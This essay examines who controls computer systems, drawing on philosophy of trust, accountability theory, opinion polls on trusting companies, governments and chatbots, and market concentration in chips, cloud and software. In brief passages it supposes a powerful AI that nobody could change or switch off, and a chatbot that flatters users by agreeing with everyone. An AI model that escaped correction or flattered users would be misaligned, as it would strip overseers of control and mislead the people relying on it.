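# Who controls computers: companies, governments or AI, and whom the public trusts

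## What it means to trust a computer, to control it and to answer for it

To control a computer system is to be able to decide what it does, who may use it and when it stops. Few people have much control in this sense over the systems they depend on. Their mail, photographs, bank accounts and medical records sit on machines that companies own and run, under laws that governments write and sometimes enforce. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds the possibility that a system might one day make such decisions itself, with no person in a position to overrule it. People disagree about how much that would change, and a common argument holds that it would change very little. With its premises numbered, the argument runs as follows:

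1. A few large companies control the computing that people depend on.
2. Those companies answer to the public only weakly.
3. Governments do not remedy this.
4. Control by a powerful AI would differ from control by these companies only in degree.

Therefore AI creates no new problem of control.

People who accept the argument disagree about whether to fear AI itself. Some think that fear is misplaced. An opinion piece in Scientific American locates the threat in AI's owners, who can use it to find and exploit people's psychological weaknesses. Others think we should worry about control by both AI and companies. An essay in Common Dreams (2017) grants that futurists are right to fear a machine that would devour the earth for its own ends, and adds that humans have already built such a force, the corporation.

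The four premises don't settle which lesson is right. An old problem can still be very bad, so anyone who concludes that fear of AI is misplaced must also assume that people can live with the control companies already have. The conclusion also doesn't follow from premise 4, because a difference in degree can still require a different response. A town needs a different plan for a river that rises ten metres than for one that rises one metre. Much also depends on what "control" and "answer to" mean in the premises. The most common reply to the argument, that one would still rather trust a company than a machine (or the reverse), relies on a notion of trust that is no clearer than those terms.

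### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most recent philosophy of trust starts from the distinction Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) between trusting people and merely relying on them. If someone has poisoned food at the local shop, customers who no longer trust it may still buy there because they have nowhere else to go. They rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, or on the poisoner's fear of the new security guards. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their good will and accepting that they could harm you, while not expecting them to. Only someone who trusts can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock, so they might have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning, but he would not have betrayed them.

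Baier also thought that trust usually has three parts: A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion over how to look after it. That discretion has limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has failed as a babysitter, however kindly he meant it, because he did more than the parents had entrusted to him. A company that stored a family's photographs would overstep in the same way if it also used them to train a face-recognition program, even if it meant well.

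Good will is a demanding test of trust, especially for a company. The philosopher Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting good will. Katherine Hawley proposed that trusting someone means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it. C. Thi Nguyen reviews both proposals in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* and notes that on such views one can trust group agents such as nations and corporations. A definition wide enough for Baier and her critics would be that trust means relying on someone or something while expecting it to act in one's interest or keep a commitment, and being open to betrayal. Reliance alone means acting on the expectation that something will work, without attributing good will or commitments to it.

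The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property, and either can exist without the other. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill argued that people should want more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, and called the popular aim of having more trust misconceived. The clients of the fraudulent financier Bernard Madoff, for example, would have done better to trust him less. A survey that finds people trust one institution more than another therefore measures their attitude and does not show whether the institution deserves their trust.

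Mark Ryan argues in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He was responding to a European Commission expert group, which had proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the people and organisations behind it. In Ryan's account, someone who trusts another is confident that the other will do something, believes the other is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it isn't done. They also think the other acts out of good will or commitment to the relationship, and may feel betrayed if the other fails them. Ryan accepts that AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability, but says it fails the others because it cannot feel moved by the fact that someone is counting on it and cannot appropriately be blamed. In his example, users of the auction site eBay rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the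 company or the people who work there. He also worries that calling a machine trustworthy lets its makers escape responsibility for what it does.

If Ryan is right, premise 4 looks doubtful, because a company could betray people while an AI could only disappoint them, which seems to be a difference in kind. His argument has limited force here, though, because it covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and sets general AI aside as speculative, whereas the premise is about a powerful AI. He also cites an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter that counts against trusting companies. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff decently only because he fears legal sanctions. They may find him reliable, but they have no reason to think him trustworthy. Likewise, if a company kept its promises purely for fear of fines, people would merely rely on it, as they would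 on the machine.

Nguyen's is probably the best reply to Ryan's general claim. Climbers speak of trusting a rope, and when a rope goes bad they feel something sharper than disappointment. Nguyen takes this talk seriously and argues that one form of trust is to stop asking whether a thing will work. The thing then becomes part of one's own thinking and acting, and its failure feels like a betrayal, as a failing memory does. He does not think ropes can be morally blamed, and he offers this unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside the form Baier described, so one could accept his account and still agree with Ryan that a machine has no good will. His example is a shopping list that he and his spouse keep in a shared Google document. Whoever is at the store buys what is on the list. Neither of them checks it, which saves effort but also means that Google could change what they buy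 by adding or deleting items. On this view, the habit of not checking gives power to whoever can alter the thing.

Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, go further than Nguyen and hold that an AI can deserve trust. Things with functions, such as hearts and navigation devices, have standards for how they ought to work, and an AI is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its standards. Critics answered with YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching and which might do so perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept the case, replying that such a system is trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theorising, which is no part of its function. The reply is consistent but awkward for users, because the company that runs a recommender decides its function. A viewer who learns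 that the system is trustworthy still has to ask what it is trustworthy at doing and whom that serves.

Fei Song, another of their critics, suggests that people can instead trust the whole network around an AI, provided that the humans in it are trustworthy and the machines reliable. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even when nothing is wrong with any of its parts. The question remains open, and *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) is a recent attempt to rework the network account.

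### Why trusting a computer means trusting people

Engineers reached a view similar to Song's in a different way. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, published his acceptance lecture for the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* opens with the question of how far one should believe a statement that a program contains no hidden malicious code.

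Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the instructions that the machine runs. Ken Thompson showed that someone could rig a compiler to slip hidden instructions into the programs it translated, including new copies of the compiler itself. The culprit could then delete every trace from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read that source would find it clean, but building it with the existing compiler would still produce a rigged one. Thompson concluded, in a passage that the technology blog Daring Fireball reprinted in *Ken Thompson* (2015): "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that this was especially true of code from companies that employed people like him. The same trick would work in other tools, down to the microcode inside the processor, and it is harder to find at lower levels.

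Even a programmer who writes every line of an application uses a compiler, an operating system and chips that other people made, and an ordinary user has written none of the software. Trusting a computer therefore means trusting many people, most of them strangers. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software might matter more than any assurance about the program. A later doctoral dissertation, cited in a reader's note on an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture, slightly reduces this dependence by setting out a countermeasure to the compiler attack, but anyone who applies it must still do so on hardware that others built.

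His advice also assumes that the people who made a program know what they put into it. Nguyen observes that this is often untrue of machine learning, where developers produce algorithms by training them and do not understand how they work. Honest developers could then vouch for their intentions but tell users much less about what the system will do. This is a better reason than Ryan's to doubt that AI differs from other company software only in degree, because it does not depend on whether a machine can have feelings.

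Peter Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, took a different lesson from the lecture. He argued that organisations should treat their important systems as fundamentally untrustworthy and guard them with independent limits on what they can do. Setting such limits requires control over the systems.

### Four kinds of control

Control of a computer system can mean at least four things. A party may own the machines or the software. It may be able to change the system, which requires passwords, keys and know-how but not the right to do so. It may have legal authority over the system, as a court does when it can order a company to alter a service or shut it down. Or the other parties may be unable to do without it, so that it can influence them by threatening to withdraw, regardless of the contracts.

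Suppose a hospital owns the software that holds its patients' records. A contractor wrote the software, and only the contractor's engineers know how to change it. A health regulator can order the hospital to stop using it. It runs on computers rented from a cloud provider, and moving it elsewhere would take a year. The hospital, the contractor, the regulator and the cloud provider could each fairly claim to control the records system.

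Evidence of one kind of control is therefore not enough to show another. A company may own a great many data centres without its customers finding it hard to leave. Premise 1 requires evidence of both, because it is about the computing that people depend on. Legislators can transfer ownership or legal authority on a fixed date, but they cannot as quickly transfer know-how or end a dependence that customers have built up over years. This matters for premise 4 too, because a powerful AI could have the kinds of control that laws are least able to remove. It might own nothing and have no legal authority, but still control a great deal if nobody else could change the systems people used, or if people depended on it too much to switch it off.

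People also cannot simply refuse to let anyone have such power over them. Baier remarked that a thing's creator or caretaker is best placed to harm it, because the same position allows them to help or injure it. An engineer who can repair the hospital's records at midnight can also wreck them. Even an engineer who never would has that power, and political philosophers use the word "domination" for being subject to a power of interference that another may use at will. People can, however, require those who hold the power to answer for how they use it.

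### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The word "may" is deliberate, because a forum that approves of the actor's explanation need not punish the actor, as long as it could have.

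Many arrangements that look like accountability have only some of these parts. A company that publishes a yearly report on how it handles users' data has explained itself, but this does not meet Bovens's definition if no one can question the report or act on it. When customers leave a service in disgust, the company suffers a consequence, but it may never have had to explain anything. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* also separates accountability as a virtue, which observers praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can hold an actor to account. A company whose managers are open and willing to listen may have the virtue but lack the mechanism, which is what Premise 2 is about.

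The premise is also about accountability to a particular forum, the public. In Bovens's *Public Accountability* (2005), the forum can be a person, an agency, the general public or even, for the devout, God. Company directors are accountable to shareholders, who hear their explanations and can vote them out, but the premise is that they are not very accountable to the public. The relevant standard is democratic accountability, meaning accountability to the people a decision affects, either directly or through elected representatives, courts and regulators.

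For an AI that acted on its own, the main difficulty would be the third part, facing consequences. It could explain its actions on request, and a court or regulator could judge it, but it is much less clear what would count as a consequence for the system itself rather than its owner. Ryan argues that the developers and the organisations that deploy AI should always bear the consequences, however independently it acts. That seems right as long as they can change or stop the system. If they no longer could, a fine would penalise them for a problem they had no power to correct.

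Accountability does not remove the need for trust, either. O'Neill (2002), in the Reith Lectures excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argued that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete. An auditor can check a company and a regulator can check the auditor, but then someone has to check the regulator, and eventually people must take somebody's word.

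## Whom the public trusts: companies, governments or AI systems

People must eventually take somebody's word about what a powerful AI is doing, so pollsters have tried to find out whose word they would take. It is not obvious that people have a settled preference for trusting companies over machines, or the reverse, though those who say they would trust one more than the other often assume so. The poll results bear on that assumption.

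### Who should run advanced AI

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey by RAND, an American research organisation, that asked this question almost directly. In March and April 2025, 2,000 US adults said whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They could pick one answer from a list in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above. The answers were weighted to match the adult population by sex, age, race, education and income.

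"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose one of the named arrangements, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government each had moderate support. When RAND asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable systems, 78% gave six or more out of ten, and 48% gave a ten.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as the answer of people with no opinion, but it was also the best answer available to someone who distrusted every body on the list. Their regression allows a partial check, because it estimates how people's other views changed the odds of their choosing each arrangement instead of "none of the above". Each extra point of importance that people gave to American leadership in AI raised the odds of every other answer, even a foreign government. This makes more sense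 if many who chose "none of the above" were not engaged with the subject than if they had considered and rejected every option. But each extra point of importance given to monitoring lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%, while it raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 12% and a multinational partnership by about 23%. The more people cared about monitoring, the more they leaned towards rejecting the whole list over picking companies, which looks like a deliberate refusal. "None of the above" probably includes both kinds of people.

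People who worried more about a Chinese lead in AI were also more likely to choose the US government or private companies. Men were more likely than women to choose companies or either partnership, and people in households earning over $50,000 a year were more likely than those in the poorest households to choose a partnership.

The question was also ambiguous. It asked about managing and operating a system, but one of the answers was "no oversight necessary", so respondents may have been thinking about either operation or oversight. Someone who wanted companies to run AI under government supervision could have chosen "public-private partnership" as the closest answer. Respondents who chose partnership may therefore have wanted to prevent anyone from holding power alone, more than they wanted any particular joint body.

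### Rules written by governments or by companies

Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a choice experiment, which infers what people care about from the options they pick. In December 2025 the polling company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person judged nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Three features of each proposal varied at random: its purpose (protecting people from AI harms or promoting AI innovation), its authors (government authorities or technology firms) and its reach (national or international). Respondents said which proposal in each pair they preferred and rated both on a seven-point scale.

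The random assignment makes the results informative. Across thousands of pairs, the proposals from governments resemble those from firms in every other respect, so if people choose the government proposals more often, authorship must be the reason.

Respondents chose government proposals slightly more often than company proposals. Government proposals won 51 or 52 times in a hundred and company proposals 48 or 49, where 50 would mean that authorship made no difference. This gap of about three percentage points was a quarter of the 12-point gap between proposals aimed at safety and those aimed at innovation, which won less often.

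That small preference appeared in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, but respondents in India and South Africa showed no significant preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by technology firms. People favoured government authority over the AI used in policing and warfare but had no clear preference about AI in the workplace. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept private authority more readily where firms are the main users of a technology, or where the state seems poorly equipped to govern it.

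The robustness checks weaken the finding further. People saw the three topics in random order, and their preference for government was about four points stronger on the second topic than on the first, and about three points stronger on the third than on the first. Those increases are as large as the average preference, so by rough arithmetic people favoured government by about a point or less on the first topic they saw. The preference for safety showed no such dependence on order. Most people in these countries seem to want AI rules to put safety first and to care much less about who writes them.

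The preference for government was almost nine points stronger among people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. It was also stronger among people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly. Being on the political left or right made little difference, which is surprising for a choice between state and private authority. Respondents who trusted technology companies preferred government only slightly, and less than other respondents did.

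The experiment also covers only who writes the rules. Someone could want a ministry to draft the regulations for AI in policing and still want a private company to own and run the system.

### Why American polls rank companies and governments differently

In most American polls, respondents rate companies and governments separately. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives results from a survey of US adults on 17–23 February 2026. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) draws on 2,036 interviews conducted between 28 August and 4 September 2025. Gallup (2026) asked about businesses in general. The table lists the questions and responses from each poll.

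| Poll | Whom it asked about | For what task | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US government | Regulate the use of AI effectively | 67% had little or no confidence |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US companies | Develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or no confidence |
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | Federal agencies | Ensure AI is developed with proper guardrails | 42% trusted them, 49% did not |
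| Fathom, August–September 2025 | Companies developing AI | Ensure AI is developed with proper guardrails | 50% trusted them, 42% did not |
| Gallup, 2026 | Businesses | Use AI responsibly | 27% trusted them a lot or some |

Pew's figures show more confidence in companies than in government, but for different tasks. A person might trust most drivers to drive sensibly more than they trust the police to catch those who don't, and still not want drivers to set the speed limit.

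Fathom's figures are better evidence that Americans prefer companies, because respondents judged everyone on the same task. Companies led federal agencies among Republicans (55% to 50%), Democrats (50% to 40%) and independents (41% to 33%). Fathom's summary makes the lead look larger by giving trust in "the federal government" as 35%, a figure from a separate question about elected officials in Washington, who scored lower than federal agencies.

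In Fathom's survey, 56% of respondents trusted independent subject matter experts, more than trusted technology companies or federal agencies. Some of the experts' lead may come from how they were described. Fathom, which promotes oversight by independent bodies, described them as including people "from groups representing the public interest", a more flattering phrase than "federal government agencies". Respondents apparently trusted large technology companies more than the federal government to build AI safely, but 71% supported guardrails to stop the power of AI from concentrating in those companies.

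Gallup's 27% is far below Fathom's 50%, although both count people who answered "a lot" or "some". The most likely explanation is that Gallup's respondents were thinking of any employer or shop that uses AI, while Fathom's were thinking of the firms that make it. Gallup's figure was down slightly from 31% in 2025.

People may also want the government to do a job that they doubt it will do. In a poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that two-thirds thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to make sure people use AI in appropriate ways. Large majorities also thought that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to gain more power. In a Fox News poll the same month, 77% of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead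 of innovation* (Balara, 2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported a later poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About four in ten trusted neither party on the issue.

Many people choose a shared arrangement when pollsters offer one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, reports that Americans want companies and government to manage AI together and tend not to think companies will manage it responsibly by themselves. That agrees with RAND's result. But only 43% of Fathom's respondents were confident that government and technology companies could work together on guardrails, and 47% were not. People may prefer a partnership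 to the other options offered without expecting it to succeed.

### Differences between countries

Americans are unusually distrustful of their government compared with people in other countries, though the size of the gap depends on the poll. In 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces the results. Across all the countries, 54% said yes. The share was highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%) and Malaysia (73%), and lowest in the United States (31%), just below Japan (32%). In Great Britain it was 39%.

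In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). Across these countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Within the European Union, about seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted it to regulate AI, but only around four in ten Greeks and Italians did.

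In that survey, 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI and 47% did not. Ipsos asked nearly the same question that year and found trust 13 points lower. A single percentage for Americans' trust in their government on AI is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the question.

Some people's trust in a foreign power to regulate AI probably has little to do with AI. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Few people know much about a foreign power's regulatory record, so they seem to rely on their general opinion of it.

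People in different countries also answer surveys differently. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which they attributed to response style. The preference for government over companies was also strongest in China, where people may hesitate to tell a polling company that they would leave the government out. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of public surveys about AI, adds that the surveys' designs often rest on Western values and assumptions, and that researchers vary in how openly they report their methods. These problems don't explain away the 50-point gap between Singapore and the United States, but gaps of five or ten points between countries deserve less confidence.

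### Do people trust chatbots more than officials?

The claim that people now trust AI more than their governments comes mostly from one source, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that gathers public views on AI. CIP runs a series of online consultations called Global Dialogues, each with about a thousand people from dozens of countries. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Elsewhere CIP gives figures of 50% and 38%. The three figures come from different questions, though people who quote them often treat them as measures of the same thing.

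In the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, 38% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The figure combines three rounds, from March, May and August 2025, and measures a belief about the quality of decisions.

The 50% is the share of people in the same rounds who trusted their chatbot to act in their best interest. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which covers the whole year, puts trust in chatbots at 55%. Neither figure compares chatbots with politicians.

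Two sources describe the 58% differently. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, a newsletter article, presents it as the share who trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests in the fourth round, against 28% who said the same of elected officials. CIP's index presents it as the share who trust chatbots *more than* representatives. If 58% trust chatbots and 28% trust officials, at least 30% must trust a chatbot and not an official, but the two numbers don't show how the rest would rank them. Someone who trusts both is counted in the 58% but might trust her representative more. The newsletter's description seems the likelier original, because it comes with a matching figure for officials. However, the newsletter is wrong to say that "thirty percent more people" trust chatbots, since the difference is thirty percentage points and 58% is more than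 twice 28%.

In all of these versions, more participants trusted chatbots than trusted officials. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher than chatbots. Still, Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) calls the comparison apples to oranges. A chatbot deals with one person at a time and can try to give each of them what they ask for, while an elected representative has to choose between constituents who want opposite things, so even a perfect one would disappoint many of them. Asking who acts in "my best interest" therefore favours chatbots.

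The participants were also unusual. The recruiting company Prolific sets quotas to give each world region its proper share of the sample, but where participants are hard to reach, it accepts people from any country in the region on a first-come, first-served basis. All participants need reliable internet access. For a later round, in which 67% of participants were under 35, the Collective Intelligence Project described its sample as young, urban and digitally engaged and said that the exercise was not a nationally representative opinion poll. In its index, it had described "a representative sample of the globe". Young people who spend a lot of time online probably use chatbots more than their neighbours do, and people tend to keep using things they trust, so the figures of 50%, 55% and 58% are likely to overstate trust among the world's population. The participants' rankings of chatbots against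 officials or companies are somewhat safer evidence, because the same people rated them all, but older people without Prolific accounts might rank them differently.

People can also use AI regularly without understanding it. Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a much larger survey, of 48,340 people in 47 countries. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% said they intentionally used AI regularly, but about half felt they did not understand AI or when and how others use it. Many people who say they trust a chatbot are probably judging it by its answers, with little idea of what produces them.

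### Accepting AI's help but not its decisions

Many people who think AI could make good decisions don't want it to decide for them. In the later Global Dialogue, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them, and 8.4% chose another human deciding for them. About half (49.7%) wanted an AI that would help them understand the issues while they made the decision themselves.

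CIP also asked people to suppose that AI decided more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One widely supported explanation was that humans should decide because the decisions affect them, not the AI. If that is their reason, more accurate AI will not change their minds.

A March 2026 poll of Americans by Quinnipiac University (2026) produced a similar result for medicine. Asked whom they would rely on to read medical scans, even if AI had proved more accurate than a human, only 3% chose the AI alone and 14% the human alone, while 81% wanted both. Quinnipiac's pollsters interpreted this as a lack of trust in AI. It could equally reflect prudence, since two readers may catch more than one, or a wish for somebody who can explain the result and answer for it. Rutgers University's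 *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), with data from August, also found people fairly comfortable with AI having a role as long as it did not make the final decision. In that survey, 76% wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers.

Experiments can show whether people respond to what an AI does or to the knowledge that it is an AI. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) reports that an AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when it was labelled as human. The experiment measured closeness in conversation, not trust in an AI deciding a court case, but it suggests that people's reluctance towards AI can persist even when it performs well, and that concealing that it is an AI can remove the reluctance.

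People resist the use of AI in politics even when it makes no decisions. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports that 77% of over 1,000 Dutch citizens surveyed thought they were unlikely to ask ChatGPT or a similar tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, while one in ten thought it likely. In Britain, the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat criticised colleagues for drafting parliamentary speeches with ChatGPT. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, by researchers who survey the British public about trust, covers both his complaint and the argument for such tools, which is that MPs face more legislation and correspondence than they can easily read. Critics fear that an MP who relies on a chatbot will be less accountable for what she says.

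Albania went much further in September 2025, when its government gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes the chatbot's job as handling public procurement, which means choosing the companies that receive government contracts. An Albanian actress has sued over the use of her likeness for Diella's face. Project Liberty presented the appointment as a sign that survey findings on trust in AI were becoming political reality. But the appointment was the government's decision, so it is weak evidence of what Albanians wanted.

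Diella's title reveals little about who is in control. A machine is attractive in procurement because nobody can bribe it or influence it through personal ties. But people must still decide what counts as a good bid, supply the data and maintain the software, and someone who wanted to steer a contract could approach them instead. Citizens who trusted Diella because it was not a politician would still have to trust whoever could change its instructions.

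### Trusting a chatbot while distrusting its maker

In CIP's index, 55% of people trusted AI chatbots, while about 34% trusted the companies that make them. CIP considers this gap dangerous because a company that people distrust can influence them through a product they trust, and many turn to that product when they are vulnerable. Across its sample, 15% used AI for emotional support every day. It may also be inconsistent to trust a chatbot but not the company that makes it.

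Part of the gap in trust between chatbots and AI companies may come from the wording of the questions. CIP asked whether people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, but it asked whether they trusted AI companies "to do what is right". A user might believe that an AI company serves its customers well but mistreats the writers whose books it trained on. To find out whether people trust chatbots more than the companies that make them, CIP would have to ask the question about best interests for the companies too.

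Suppose many of them still said no. They could mean only that they rely on the chatbot, as Baier's customers relied on the shopkeeper, because it has given good answers so far and they expect more. In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier separates the trust people have in someone they know from social trust, which rests on laws and technologies that push strangers to behave well. Social trust falls between personal trust and mere reliance. Schneier does not know his Uber driver, but the app watches them both and each wants a good rating, so neither expects the other to cheat. A chatbot user could similarly think poorly of the company but count on competitors and courts to keep it in line. That position is coherent, but the user's confidence is really in the competitors and courts, and the user ought to give it up wherever those are weak.

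Trust in the fuller sense, the expectation that a chatbot will keep acting in the user's interest, is harder to defend because it depends on whoever can change the chatbot. Its maker could alter the model tonight, or instruct it to recommend an advertiser's products, and the user might not notice. It therefore makes little sense to trust a chatbot while believing that its maker would betray its users, however good the chatbot is now.

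This objection is weaker when the developer cannot alter the model a person uses. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. A user who keeps a copy on her own machine can prevent the developer from changing it, so she could reasonably trust that copy and distrust the developer's next release. She would still depend on what the developer put into her copy, for the reason Thompson gave about compilers. Most people use chatbots that run on a company's computers and lack even this limited protection.

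People's stated trust in a chatbot is weak evidence that it deserves trust. In CIP's index, 44.5% of people felt more certain of their beliefs after talking to an AI, and only 4.8% felt less certain. Some of them may have checked their opinions and found them sound, but a chatbot that agreed with everyone would produce the same figures. People would probably like that chatbot for agreeing with them, and would then trust it partly because of a fault.

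Stated distrust needs the same caution. Between 2024 and February 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The government can't have become both worse and better at regulating AI, so unless the two groups mean different things by "effectively", at least one was judging something other than the government's competence. Such opinions still have consequences. Sargent and colleagues argue that a technically sound system of oversight may meet resistance if the public distrusts the body in charge. For a new federal regulator, that resistance could shift from one party's supporters to the other's after an election.

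## How a few companies control the computing that others depend on

People's distrust of technology companies would matter less if people could easily do without these companies. Premise 1, that a few large companies control the computing people depend on, implies that they can't. Testing this premise means looking at several markets, because a single chatbot answer depends on chips, data centres, an AI model, an application and the operating system of the user's phone, and different companies lead in each.

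### From chips to applications

Nvidia designs most of the chips on which companies train and run AI models. Estimates of its share vary, partly because not every analyst counts the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Google also sells some of its chips to other data-centre operators, and TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that these sales helped double Google Cloud's revenue in a year.

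Like Apple and most other chip designers, Nvidia pays another company to make its chips, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC had an estimated 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) lists Samsung next at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. Samsung had 12.4% at the start of 2023, according to UDN's *中芯進逼三星搶當晶圓二哥 全球排名恐將洗牌* (2026). TSMC relies on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

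Many of these chips go into data centres where cloud providers rent out computing. According to Synergy Research Group figures reported by TelecomTV, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26% of worldwide cloud infrastructure revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that 90–100% of British mobile devices ran on Apple's or Google's platform, and each company runs the main app store on its own platform. In October 2025 the CMA gave both companies "strategic market status" in mobile platforms, which allows it to impose rules on their conduct, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. A year later the CMA proposed the same status for Microsoft in business software, after finding that Microsoft had a strong position in PC and server operating systems, databases,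 security and office software. Microsoft disagrees and says customers can use its products alongside competing ones. The CMA has until 13 February 2027 to decide, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

The lead is less settled among companies that sell AI models. In late 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on large language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. It estimated that OpenAI's share had been 50% in 2023. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its estimates deserve some caution.

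The applications people see often come from companies that are also strong in another layer of computing. About 20 million people in the UK use Microsoft's business software each month, according to the CMA, and Google handles more than 90% of British web searches. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each offer a chatbot built on their own models.

A large market share doesn't always bring much control over users. TSMC's share is far bigger than Amazon's, but Amazon can quickly suspend a customer's account, while TSMC can do little about how anyone uses a chip once it has left the factory. TSMC's power lies mostly in deciding whose chips to make first. That matters a good deal when its most advanced production lines are full, as The Tribune reports they were in the second quarter.

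### How companies exercise control

Companies that supply software or computing set the terms of use, and most users never negotiate them. Large customers face restrictive terms too. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) reports that businesses that already hold licences for certain Microsoft products usually cannot use them on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

Companies can also change software after customers have installed it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Falcon, a program that monitors Windows computers for attacks. The update made Falcon look for 21 inputs when it had only 20. Because Falcon runs in the most privileged part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Technicians had to repair many of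 them by hand. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days.

Those 8.5 million devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the disruption was widespread because Falcon's users included airlines, hospitals and banks. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of the program as a precaution, but that setting did not cover this type of update. CrowdStrike, rather than the computers' owners, decided what the machines would run that morning. The company has since given customers more control over when such updates arrive.

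A company can influence what people do by choosing the default setting. Evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google showed that Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine in other companies' browsers and on their phones. Users could change the setting in a few taps, but the size of the payment suggests that Google expected most of them not to.

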